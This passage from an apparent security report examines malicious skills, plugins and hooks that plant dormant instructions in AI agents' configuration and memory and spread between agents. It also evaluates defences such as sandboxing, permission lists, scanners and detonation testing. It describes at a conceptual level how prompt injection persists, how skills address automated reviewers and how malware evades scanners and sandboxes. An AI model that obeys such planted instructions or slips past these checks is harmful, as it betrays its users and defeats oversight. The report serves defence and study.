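With these numbers, a defender could end the growth just by halving the spread from networked to isolated agents, which would reduce bc to 0.11, below the threshold. So a link between two groups that each look safe may be the best place to intervene. Restricting messages reduces the number of contacts, read-only configuration makes an infection less likely to last, and faster detection gives an infected agent less time to pass it on.

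The calculation applies only to the early stage of an outbreak and assumes that infected agents act independently. It also leaves out distribution through a registry, which can deliver a malicious skill to thousands of people even if the spectral radius is zero.

### No public case has followed the whole path

Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a dormant rule reached many agents and led them to cause large-scale destruction. Several incidents involved some of these steps. In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of the Amazon Q coding assistant's add-on for Visual Studio Code, but a syntax error kept it from running. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through npm packages in November 2025, carried code to destroy files in the user's home directory if its other functions failed. In May 2026, a related attack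 added a hook to Claude Code's settings that ran password-stealing code at the start of each session. Matsuoka warns against treating these cases together as proof that anyone has completed the whole sequence, because each is evidence only for separate steps.

Reports since then have not described a complete case either. TechRadar's *New Windows malware lays dormant until a custom command activates it*, from late August, describes SLEEPWALKER, a program that can sit idle for weeks until it receives a specially crafted network signal. It has dormancy and a trigger, but it is conventional malware, not an agent extension. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* that in October a malicious agent searched the internet for exposed language models and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. This case most closely matches the peer route, but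 mining steals computing power and does not destroy data.

Two reports from November concern other kinds of attack. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes wide distribution through extensions, but not a common activation. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes intruders who ran autonomous agents as their own tools rather than activating something dormant in the victims' agents. The letssendit operator did coordinate other people's agents, but to collect money. Private incidents may exist, and the absence of a public case is weak evidence of how likely a future one is.

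### Written warnings compared with outside enforcement

The easiest control to add is a warning in the agent's own instructions. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentWorm* against a self-spreading attack that they built for OpenClaw and ran only on isolated machines. They counted the attack as successful if it saved itself in the agent's configuration, ran after a restart and passed itself on. Without a defence, it succeeded in 65% of trials across four models.

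Adding warnings taken from real community templates made the attacks less successful. General advice to be careful reduced the success rate to 55%, a rule to treat outside content as data, not instructions, reduced it to 53%, and an explicit ban on changing configuration files at the request of outsiders reduced it to 37%. Attacks that arrived through a skill were harder to stop, and still succeeded half the time under the strictest warning. The warning usually failed because the model read it in the same file as the planted instructions and gave both equal weight.

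The main argument for enforcing permissions outside the model is that a planted instruction can't change the rules, even if it manipulates the model's output. In this design, the model can only propose actions, and a separate program checks each one against fixed rules before it runs.

### Permission lists

A permission list specifies which operations an agent may perform, on which files or services, and sometimes how often. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw's built-in restrictions on shell commands, allowing only a few that read files or blocking every command. None of the attack's harmful commands ran. However, the planted instructions still reached the configuration file in 75% of trials, compared with 79% without the restriction, and spread in 70%, compared with 76%.

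The permission list failed to contain the attack because it did not cover the separate tool that OpenClaw uses to write files. The infected agents looked harmless but kept infecting others, and the harmful commands would have worked again as soon as somebody relaxed the rules. A permission list therefore has to cover every way an agent can act, including background hooks, automatic retries and configuration changes.

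Under the principle of least privilege, the list would give each extension only the access its job requires. It would have to replace two existing arrangements. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that skills and plugins inherit the agent's full privileges. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) examined OpenClaw's code from March and found that skills declare their own permissions, with no independent check that they keep to them.

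Rules that limit what extensions may do take work to write and block some legitimate tasks. Matsuoka cites CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's actions. It completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test while maintaining its security guarantee.

For actions that are hard to cover with fixed rules, Ge tested using a second language model to judge whether each proposed action fits the user's task. The better-balanced judges caught between 75% and 94% of calls by malicious skill plugins. They did worse on these than on other attacks because a malicious plugin also does its advertised job, so it partly fits the task. The judges that worked best typically added about a second to each action.

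False alarms are a larger problem than they appear from these percentages. On the Chinese version of Ge's main test, GPT-4o-mini caught 93% of malicious calls and wrongly blocked 3.2% of harmless ones. If one call in a hundred were malicious, only about 23% of blocked calls would be malicious. Ge's attackers also did not adapt to the judging model. Matsuoka cites research in which adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. A judging model is therefore better used to supplement fixed rules than to replace them.

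### Approval for consequential actions

Matsuoka recommends an independent check, and human approval where appropriate, for actions such as using credentials, sending external messages, running code, making purchases, exporting data and anything irreversible. This limits the agent's authority without requiring anyone to predict every harmful action.

Requiring approvals burdens the user. Zhang and colleagues collected complaints about OpenClaw's approval system, including one from an operator who reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. Another user reported that choosing "Always Allow" for one harmless command also approved the shell that ran it, so other commands could run without approval.

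Human approval can fail even when the software works, because of the consent gap and because someone who sees dozens of routine requests a day will probably read them less carefully. The defence tests in *AgentWorm* did not measure how many attacks human approval stops. Approval seems most useful for a small number of clearly described actions, such as "delete all backups," where the user can see from the request what is at stake.

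### Separate credentials

According to Niu and colleagues, agents like OpenClaw typically use one shared set of credentials for all outgoing requests, whatever prompted them. An extension that needs only the calendar may therefore also be able to use the key to the email account. The remedy is to give each task its own short-lived, narrowly scoped credential.

Checking such credentials takes almost no time. In Ge's prototype, verifying a signed token and the format of the accompanying data took less than 0.02 milliseconds per call. Ge measured only the delay, not how many attacks the tokens would prevent. Managing the permissions takes more effort, since somebody has to decide what each task needs and update the permissions when the task changes.

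Separation fails if a credential's scope is too broad, as it was for the token the Amazon Q attacker used. It also fails if one agent can read secrets and pass them to another that can send them out. Matsuoka therefore recommends that no single agent run have both unrestricted access to secrets and unrestricted outside communication.

Backups should have their own credentials, which ordinary agents cannot use. This is probably the best place for a small organization to start, because it involves few accounts and protects recovery on all three routes. At least one copy should be offline or administered separately.

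### Isolated execution

Isolation runs an agent's tools in a closed environment, usually a container, so that they cannot reach the rest of the machine. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their attack with OpenClaw's sandbox turned on, it failed completely with every model and delivery method. The agent could still be persuaded to edit its configuration, but it edited a temporary copy that disappeared at the end of the session. The next session started clean, so the attack could not run or spread.

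This is the strongest measured result for any single built-in control in the study, and it follows more from the sandbox's design than from the number of trials. The result covers attacks that depend on changing files on the host machine. A sandboxed agent can still send out secrets it can read if the network is open, and an attacker may find a flaw that lets code escape. A sandbox around the agent's tools also would not necessarily confine OpenClaw plugins, which run inside the agent's main process. In the tests by Niu and colleagues, attacks through malicious plugins succeeded every time on platforms without added defences, whichever model the agent used.

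Few users seem to turn on isolation. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files public on GitHub in April 2026, and none enabled the sandbox. Only three of the files restricted commands, while 51 required authentication to connect to the agent. Authentication keeps strangers from using the agent directly, but it does not help when harmful instructions arrive through a skill the owner installed. The files included templates and old backups, so they are not a representative sample of running agents.

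Inconvenience may explain some of this, because people install agents to change their files, and a strict sandbox discards those changes or makes the user copy them out. A common compromise is to give the agent one writable project folder and keep its configuration, credentials and other files out of reach.

### Read-only configuration and controlled memory

If an agent's configuration files are read-only, neither the agent nor an extension can plant a dormant rule in them while the agent runs. The owner changes them through a separate, trusted process. However, the agent can no longer adjust its own standing instructions, which some users want it to do.

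Memory is more difficult, because an agent has to write to it to be useful. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, propose a defence built around the moment when saved text returns to the agent. In the attacks they studied, the agent saved an outsider's text, read it again later and then acted on it. Their system breaks this sequence in four places:

- The agent cannot write to its core configuration.
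- New memories go into a holding area. A program outside the model admits them to trusted memory only if they have an approved format, source and scope, carry little authority and expire after a set time.
- The system labels files that may contain an outsider's text, and does not let an agent with dangerous powers read them back in.
- After an agent reads an email, web page or other untrusted source, it loses the power to take risky actions without approval.

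The researchers applied the system to one of the three agent frameworks they had attacked, and it blocked every attack sequence they had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued, but they have withheld measurements of the added delay while the affected developers prepare fixes. They also prove that the design stops this kind of spread if the system monitors every relevant read and action, its labels survive restarts, the starting files are clean, and the model can never clear a label itself. A program with direct, unmonitored access to the disk would violate the first condition.

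The restrictions could be severe in daily use. An assistant that handles email reads untrusted text in nearly every task, so it would often need someone's approval to send messages or run programs. Free-form notes, even harmless ones, also could not enter trusted memory. These controls are meant to keep harmful text from becoming established in an agent's memory or configuration. An agent that already contains such text still needs both reset.

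### Limits on messages between agents

Blocking messages between agents directly disrupts the peer route. In one framework, Zha and Wang found that disabling messaging stopped the attack from spreading, though it could still persist in an agent. Disabling file writing but not messaging stopped it from persisting but still let it spread. Only a configuration with minimal permissions stopped both, and it also stopped the agent from doing its normal work.

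As a less drastic measure, an organization can let agents exchange only messages in a fixed format, such as a task number and a status, and ban automatic forwarding. It can also limit how many other agents each one may contact. In a simulation based on their laboratory results, Zhang and colleagues assumed that operators cleaned half of all infected agents in every round. The infection died out when each agent contacted one other per round, but persisted when each contacted two or more. The simulation treats all agents as alike and probably overstates how easily an attack would spread in practice, but it suggests that cleaning alone may not be enough when agents contact each other often.

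Ge's design adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which proves who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. However, an infected agent could still sign a harmful message correctly. Agents can also influence one another without messages, through shared files and memory, or by recommending a skill that the recipient then downloads from a registry. Limits that cover only chat channels would leave those paths open.

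### What hardening costs in usefulness

Niu and colleagues ran 406 attack tasks on several platforms, including SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with added defences. With the model GPT-5.4, the attack success rate was 70% on OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw. Part of the improvement came from removing features that attackers could use, such as plugins bundled with skills. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was about 22% on every platform, so the added defences made almost no difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw was more vulnerable than OpenClaw to some kinds of attack.

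*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a different set of 330 attack cases, tested on seven agent systems with four leading models. The attacks succeeded more than half the time against most of the systems. The others resisted better but lost significant functionality. Matsuoka warns that people will switch off or bypass a control that blocks too much legitimate work, or ask for broad exceptions to it.

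## Listing and scanning extensions before installation

Permission limits protect only the machines where they are applied, and many organizations do not know which of their machines run extensions. An inspection therefore starts with an inventory of installed extensions. The organization then uses the same inventory whenever someone wants to add a new one.

### The inventory

Skills are the easiest extensions to find because each has a SKILL.md file. Codex CLI keeps them in .codex/skills and Gemini CLI in .gemini/skills. Snyk (2026), which sells security tools to developers, gives an example scan of .agents/skills. These folders can exist in a user's home directory and inside projects, so searching the whole disk for SKILL.md is safer than checking one folder.

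MCP servers and hooks are easier to miss because they may be only a few lines in a settings file. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a skill named Lark Agent whose .mcp.json file gave anyone who installed it a preconfigured connection to the attacker's workspace. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill named project-init whose setup script added a hook to .claude/settings.json. Every later agent session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. An inventory of skill folders would list both skills but not the server or the hook.

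The search should also cover plugins, code editor add-ons and the text files that an agent loads at startup. Snyk advises users to check SOUL.md and MEMORY.md for unauthorized changes. Its free scanner, mcp-scan, examines installed skills and MCP settings, and another Snyk tool lists the AI models and MCP servers in use.

For each extension, the inventory needs enough detail to answer questions that may come up months later:

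| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Publisher | Finding everything else from an account that turns out to be malicious |
| Source, such as a registry or repository | Knowing which checks the extension went through, if any |
| Version and installation date | Finding the machines that received a bad release |
| Hash of every file | Recognizing the same file under another name |
| Permissions, both declared and apparently needed | Comparing the extension's access with its advertised job |
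| Outside addresses in its text and code | Comparing its connections with its documentation |

A hash is a file's digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one character. Unit 42 published hashes, skill names and outside addresses for the malicious skills it found on ClawHub. A company with a complete inventory can search for all of these at once instead of examining every machine.

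### Look-alike names and near copies

A list of forbidden names is the easiest defence to set up, but attackers can get around it with little effort. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* lists the 341 malicious skills that the company found on ClawHub at the start of February 2026. By Koi's count, 29 of them imitated the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool, with misspellings such as clawhubb and cllawhub. Many others added five random characters to an ordinary name, as in auto-updater-161ks. A program can produce any number of such names. Within about two weeks, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824.

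Names also don't show which skills are related. Liu, Chen and colleagues traced 85 malicious skills, each impersonating a different brand, to one publisher. All 85 contained the same 26 lines of text, so a search for those lines would have found them all.

A hash finds exact copies under any name, but it misses any copy the attacker has changed. One malicious skill in the same study was a copy of a legitimate 484-line skill for making presentations, with three lines added. Those lines made the agent run a "backup" script that silently uploaded the user's files. Someone skimming the copy would probably have missed them, and the copy's hash matched neither the original nor any known malware. A line-by-line comparison with the original would have shown the added lines immediately. The same comparison suits the fake coding skills of the TrojanPony campaign.

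### What each kind of scanner looks for and misses

Static scanning examines an extension's text and code without running it. The simplest scanners use pattern rules, which search for suspicious strings. One rule might flag a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it, and another might flag code that reads a setting with "token" or "secret" in its name. Rules are fast, and a reviewer can see why a rule raised an alert.

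However, the same strings appear in harmless software. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined harmless skills that Skill Scanner, an open-source tool from Cisco, had flagged as malicious. A rule against code injection flagged an ordinary Python function that prepares text searches. Other rules flagged made-up passwords in test files and a standard command that clears a cache. At most 1.1% of the flagged skills were malicious, a figure that assumes the scanner caught every malicious one.

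A publisher of skills for researchers had a similar experience with a scan of its library. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 11 skills received a critical finding, and that 8 of these named a credential setting in their header. According to the publisher's notes, skills routinely trigger such rules by reading their own key and calling their own service. The publisher has an interest in clearing its own work, and the notes are older than the scan. But a reviewer can test the explanation by checking whether each key is sent to the service it belongs to.

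Code-flow analysis follows data through a program, so it can raise an alert when the contents of a password file reach a network request, even if the two steps are far apart in the code. *SkillsMetric* (Chen and Ji, 2026) combined this analysis with pattern rules and three other checks, and tested them together on 2,266 skills with 16 types of attack. The combination caught 93% of data theft but only 42% of prompt injection, and none of the attacks that destroyed files with common shell commands. Code-flow analysis can trace theft because the secret data moves to the network. Deletion sends nothing out and uses the same commands as routine cleanup, and prompt injection can be a sentence in the instructions rather than code.

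A language-model reviewer reads the instructions and scripts together and judges whether they fit the skill's advertised purpose. It can recognize a harmful request in ordinary prose, but it has to decide whether an action such as installing a helper program is a normal step or an attack. Attackers can also target the reviewer, as in the skill that contained a note to automated reviewers.

Guo and colleagues compared these approaches on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They tested nine scanners in twelve configurations, six of which are shown here. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches.

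| Scanner | Recall | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanner AI-Infra-Guard, which ClawHub lists as A.I.G., caught over 99% of attacks made through code but only 75% of those made through instructions alone. It did worst on skills that slip biased or false content into an agent's answers, catching 36% of them. Honest skills also shape what an agent says, so the reviewer has to judge whether a skill does so for the user's benefit.

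These figures measure how many kinds of attack a scanner can recognize, not how well it does against current attackers. The researchers generated 3,214 of the malicious skills with a language model and spread them roughly evenly over 108 combinations of method and purpose. On the 703 malicious skills collected from real registries, VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9%. Most of those skills delivered conventional malware, which antivirus engines are good at detecting. VirusTotal caught 99% of that group but only 3 of 33 skills that stole credentials.

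The false-positive figures are also biased, because the harmless skills in the sample were ClawHub's most downloaded and had already passed the registry's screening. That screening included VirusTotal for much of 2026, so VirusTotal's near-perfect result may partly reflect how the researchers chose the sample.

Anyone who runs several scanners must decide what to do when they disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) provides a public dataset for studying this, with ClawHub's own verdict on each skill alongside the results of three scanners. In *Context Matters* (2026), at least one scanner flagged 19% of the skills on skills.sh, far too many to treat every flag as proof that a skill is malicious. Guo and colleagues paired scanners for software packages with tools against prompt injection. Some pairs caught every malicious skill, but pairs that caught all or nearly all of them often flagged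 most of the harmless skills too.

All these results also assume that the attacker has not adapted to the scanner. SkillCloak, a method from *Cloak and Detonate* (2026), disguises malicious skills so that they still work but static scanners miss them.

### The November 2026 benchmark

Open-source scanners did less well in a smaller test. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. They first used a separate set of 560 skills to choose how many alerts should count as a detection. For Cisco's scanner with a language model, they instead used the tool's own verdict of safe or unsafe.

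| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Recall | False positives, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 0.33 | 17 |
| YARA, with public rule collections | 73 | 0.91 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default | 73 | 0.91 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 0.85 | 40 |

Alert counts from OSS-Detect-Backdoor and YARA, two general tools for finding suspicious code, were a poor guide to whether a skill was malicious. YARA raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. Cisco's default scanner did better but still flagged more than half of the harmless skills.

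Adding a language model made Cisco's scanner worse on both measures. The researchers used Qwen3:8B, a small model that they ran on their own machines. Guo and colleagues had used GPT-5.4-mini, and their recall rose from 35.6% to 92.7%, though false positives also rose. The November result is therefore weak evidence about language-model reviewers in general.

The two studies also report different recall for Cisco's default scanner, 0.91 in one and 0.36 in the other, perhaps partly because Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert of any kind as a detection. Some of their false positives may also be correct detections, because 200 of the 300 skills counted as harmless in their whole collection came from a public list of recommended skills and had not been independently checked for security.

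### How common malicious skills are

The value of an alert depends on how common malicious skills are, and published estimates differ by a factor of about 75. One estimate comes from Snyk, where Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) confirmed malicious skills by hand.

| Estimate | Where and when | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, 1 February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
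| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, 3 February 2026 | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |

Koi's figure is high because of the ClawHavoc campaign. Without the campaign's 335 skills, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. An estimate made during a large campaign can thus be fifty times higher than one made for the same marketplace at a quieter time. By mid-February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen below 8%.

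Snyk examined the same registry in the same week and reported far fewer malicious skills, mainly because it counted only cases that a person had confirmed. It did not have time to review every skill its scanner had flagged. The scanner reported critical findings in 534 skills, or 13.4%, which is close to Koi's share, although a critical finding does not prove malice. Snyk's headline confusingly refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads," which is the number of skills with a security flaw of any severity. The article itself reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads.

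The lowest estimate counts only skills that misbehaved in a sandbox and that two researchers then judged malicious, so it is a lower bound. Liu, Chen and colleagues later reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and concluded that 93% contained triggers their test had not set off. If 93% of all 4,130 were malicious, the true share of malicious skills would be about 4%. However, the same researchers describe most of the 605 unconfirmed skills that had behaved suspiciously in the sandbox as harmless tools, such as password managers and security-testing software. Those 605 are among the 4,130, so the two findings are hard to reconcile.

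### How many alerts are correct

At such low rates, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. The best system in the November study, which combined static scanning with sandbox evidence and a language model, had a recall of 0.85 and flagged 5 of 60 harmless skills, or 8.3%. Suppose a registry of 100,000 skills used it:

| | 0.16% malicious | 12% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 12,000 |
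| Caught | 136 | 10,200 |
| Missed | 24 | 1,800 |
| Harmless skills | 99,840 | 88,000 |
| False alarms | 8,320 | 7,333 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 1.6% | 58% |

Both columns use the same detector and have nearly the same number of false alarms, so the difference comes from the number of malicious skills. At ten minutes per alert, staff at the registry with few malicious skills would spend about 1,400 hours reviewing alerts to find 136 of them. Cisco's default scanner would do worse, with only 0.3% of its alerts correct at the lower rate and 18% at the higher one.

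A sample of 60 harmless skills is too small to determine the false-positive rate precisely. With 5 false alarms among 60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8% to 18.4%. The share of alerts that are correct could therefore range from 0.7% to 5% at the lower prevalence, and from 39% to 81% at the higher one. For half of the alerts to be correct at 0.16% prevalence, the detector could raise at most one false alarm per 730 harmless skills. Researchers would need to test a detector on thousands of harmless skills to show that it meets this standard.

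Snyk's claim of no false positives needs the same caution. Its critical-level detectors flagged none of 100 popular skills, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Snyk measured its claimed recall of 90% to 100% on its 76 confirmed malicious skills, which its staff had found by reviewing what the scanner flagged, so malicious skills that the scanner missed could not lower the score.

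False alarms are a much lighter burden for a company than for a registry. A company that considers 50 new skills a year would get about four false alarms from the same detector, and one person could examine them all in an afternoon. The company can use a sensitive scanner as long as somebody reads the alerts instead of automatically rejecting every flagged skill.

### Files that the scanner never read

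A scanner can also report no problems because it skipped the file containing the harmful command. In omnicogg, the skill with the oversized README, the command was at the start of that file, so a scanner that read just the first page would have found it. Unit 42 writes that ClawScan was still reviewing the skill in mid-May, but includes a screenshot of the audit page showing a Pass from ClawScan, VirusTotal and a third check. Users could download the skill under either status.

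Scanners can leave files unread for reasons other than size. Koi found Windows malware in password-protected archives that an automated scanner could not open. Users could open them with the password printed in the skill's instructions. A scanner can also run out of time, lack support for a file type or stop with an error.

An unscanned file must therefore never count as clean. A useful scan report lists every file and shows whether the scanner read all of it, and an extension with even one unread file does not pass. ClawHub already applies this principle when it rejects skills that contain compiled Python files.

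### A rule for pass, review and reject

Nobody has published a test of a complete rule for acting on scan results, but the evidence supports one along these lines:

- Pass an extension if the scanner read every file, no alert remains unexplained, the publisher is the one the user expects, and the permissions and outside addresses fit the advertised job. The pass applies only to files with the recorded hashes.
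- Review an extension if any scanner raises an alert, any file went unread, the name closely resembles another, or the extension adds a hook, an MCP server or a line to the agent's memory. Nobody installs it during the review.
- Reject an extension if its files match known malware, if it sends credentials anywhere other than the service they belong to, or if it has the agent hide its actions from the user. Also reject it if it requires a program from an unrelated site or an archive that a scanner cannot open.

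The ban on outside prerequisites would stop many attacks. Of the 703 real malicious skills in the collection, 86% required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*, advises organizations to remove skills that depend on outside downloads or copied commands. The rule will sometimes reject a legitimate skill with a poorly designed installer, but the user can then get the program directly from its maker.

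Reviewers can use automated screening to choose which extensions to read first. *SkillScreen* (2026) presents a detector that scores a skill's written instructions and sends high-scoring skills to human review. The detector does not cover harmful behaviour that exists only in bundled code, so scripts need a separate check. Sorting alerts by severity alone is risky, because the most elaborate malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues found had a smaller share of high-severity features than the simplest ones.

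The reviewer's main task is to compare what the extension does with what its documentation describes. In the same study, 73% of the malicious skills had capabilities that nobody could have inferred from their public descriptions. An unexplained address or an undocumented script is therefore more suspicious than an ordinary request for an access key. If the files alone do not show whether the extension is malicious, it should stay uninstalled until somebody has run it in a sandbox.

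## Running a suspect extension in a sandbox

A sandbox run, also called detonation, executes a suspect extension in an isolated, recorded environment so that a defender can see what it does. It is most useful for extensions whose files look harmless. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a file-organizing skill with a rule that selects files ending in .json and sends them off for "review," which sounds like ordinary housekeeping. On a machine with a file named auth.json, which typically holds login details, the rule steals them.

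Sandbox testing of extensions is older than AI agents. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites Hulk, a system that ran 48,332 browser add-ons, and SkillExplorer, which ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. Agents make the job harder because the same extension may attack in one run and not in the next, depending on whether the model follows its instructions.

### Setting up the run

The tester starts with a disposable container that holds an agent, the suspect extension and nothing of value. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill in its own Docker container, under an account without administrator rights. The skill's original files were read-only, so the skill could not alter them. The containers ran on a virtual machine, which is a sensible extra safeguard in case malware escapes its container.

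The choice of model affects the result, because one model may refuse a harmful instruction that another would follow. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reports sandbox runs with GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, while Truong-Le and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. An organization should at least test with the agent and model its own staff use.

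The tester then adds decoys, such as fake login keys, access tokens and password files, where real ones would be. A decoy key sent from the container to a service it does not belong to is strong evidence of theft. The decoys have to suit the extension. The file organizer would look harmless in an empty folder, so its test needs a fake auth.json. Lan and Xiao also provide stand-ins for missing programs, including an imitation Gmail command that records what the skill tries to do with it.

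During the run, the sandbox records network traffic, the programs that start, the files that change and the tools the agent calls. Truong-Le and colleagues compared snapshots of the home and temporary folders taken before and after each run, which would reveal a new login key or an altered memory file. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) separates the skill's own events from those caused by the sandbox starting up and the agent's software running. One simple way to separate them is to run the same tasks without the extension and compare the two logs.

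Testers disagree about whether to let a skill's traffic reach the internet. Liu, Chen and colleagues recorded outgoing connections but did not forward them, which protects outsiders and keeps the attacker from receiving anything. However, a skill that downloads its harmful part would have failed to do so. SkillDetonate, a research system for testing skills, connects directly to the internet, so it can observe later stages of an attack but risks contacting a live attacker.

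Most skills do nothing until the agent uses them, so the tester needs tasks that call for the skill. Liu, Chen and colleagues had a model write a typical, an unusual and an adversarial request for each skill. Lan and Xiao first list what the skill could affect, such as files, memory, websites or the command line. They then generate realistic requests aimed at the risky parts, along with the files each request needs. For the file organizer, one such request could be to tidy a project folder that contains the decoy.

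Some runs fail before the extension does anything, because a file is missing or the agent never loads the skill. Lan and Xiao have a model diagnose and repair such runs, up to a fixed number of attempts. If the evidence is still incomplete, they label the skill "uncertain" rather than benign. *From Instructions to Exploits* likewise treats refusals, timeouts and gaps in monitoring as inconclusive.

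If the agent refuses to carry out a harmful instruction, no theft takes place, but Lan and Xiao still count the skill as malicious because it contains the instruction. Truong-Le and colleagues add that an agent's statement that it refused to send passwords does not prove that anything sent them. The statement counts against the skill only if the instruction to send them appears in the skill's own files.

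### The search through 98,380 skills

The largest published search for malicious skills that included sandbox runs is the January 2026 study by Liu, Chen and colleagues. It narrowed the collection in three steps:

| Stage | Skills left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from two registries | 98,380 | |
| Suspicious after static scanning | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Showed signs of harm when run | 762 | 17.8% |
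| Confirmed by two reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

The researchers searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns and had a language model read the instructions. They then ran each of the 4,287 flagged skills in a container with decoy keys and a 60-second time limit. The agent used each skill three to five times with different inputs. A skill went to human review if it sent out decoy credentials, contacted an undocumented address, decoded and ran hidden code, or unexpectedly used administrator rights.

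Two of the researchers then independently reviewed all 762 skills. They read the logs and code, compared each skill's behavior with its documentation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. A skill counted as malicious only if both gave it at least a 2. They report agreeing on 94.5% of the skills, which would leave about 42 disagreements, but they mention resolving only 9. The registries later did their own review and removed all 157 confirmed skills, which gives the labels some outside support.

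The researchers also report a precision of 99.6%, meaning that 99.6% of flagged skills were malicious. They measured it on 300 skills, half from their own confirmed list and half from skills with no static flags. This made the test easy, because it left out harmless skills that look suspicious, such as password managers. In the actual search, only 21% of the skills with runtime signs turned out to be malicious, and two people had to work out which. The researchers also report an average of 0.6 false positives per round of testing. With 30 malicious skills per round, precision would be at most 98%.

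The design could miss several kinds of attack. The researchers ran none of the 94,093 skills that passed static scanning, except those they checked for the precision test, so a malicious skill that got past the scanner would probably never have been run in the sandbox. The runs were too short to catch many delayed attacks, and a skill could have detected the container and done nothing harmful there. The researchers later reviewed 413 unconfirmed skills and judged that 1.9% stored something harmful in one session and ran it in a later one. If that share holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed skills, the test missed about 78 attacks of this kind.

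One confirmed malicious skill, Stealth Ops, downloaded a second program only if it had administrator rights, was on a company's live system and was running outside working hours. Two others stayed dormant until a particular codeword arrived through Claude Code's hooks. A one-minute run in an ordinary test container would probably not meet any of these conditions.

### How runtime evidence improved detection

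Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much sandbox evidence helps. They gave the same language-model system different evidence about the same 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | False positives, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's files only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Files and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Files and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
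| Files, static findings and sandbox evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and it is low if either one is low. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With all the evidence, the system flagged 73 skills, of which 68 were malicious, so its precision was 68/73, or 0.93. It caught 68 of 80 malicious skills, so its recall was 0.85. These give an F1 of 0.89.

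An F1 score can be misleading if most of the test skills are malicious, as they were here. A detector that flagged all 140 skills would score 0.73, slightly higher than the system's score when it had only the files. The score also falls when malicious skills are rare. In a registry where 0.16% of skills are malicious, the best version of this system would have an F1 of about 0.03.

The comparison still supports sandbox runs, because adding runtime evidence to the files let the system catch 9 more malicious skills and eliminated 16 false positives. Static findings on their own made the system flag so few skills that it missed 52 malicious ones, but combined with the sandbox evidence, they helped it catch 5 more without adding false positives.

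These sandbox runs were not full detonations, because the researchers told the agent to skip dangerous steps and record what it had skipped. Some of the evidence therefore concerns steps that a skill called for but the agent did not carry out. Each skill ran only once, for at most 300 seconds, and a second run might have produced different results.

One of the five false positives was research-lookup, a skill whose setup instructions downloaded and ran an installer from its vendor. It also sent an access key to the service the key was for. The sandbox evidence gave it a risk score of 27.5, below the threshold of 35, but the language model classified it as malware and scored it 92. The final report described the installer as harmless in one place and dangerous in another, a contradiction that a human reader could have caught.

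### SkillDetonate and Runtime Skill Audit

A decoy key is easy to recognize if it leaves the sandbox unchanged, but malware may encrypt it first. SkillDetonate, the detection system in *Cloak and Detonate*, deals with this by tracking the data. When a skill tries to read a sensitive file, the sandbox returns a unique marker instead of the contents. The system then follows the marker from program to program and through the agent's conversation. It raises an alert if data derived from the marker goes to an unapproved address, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

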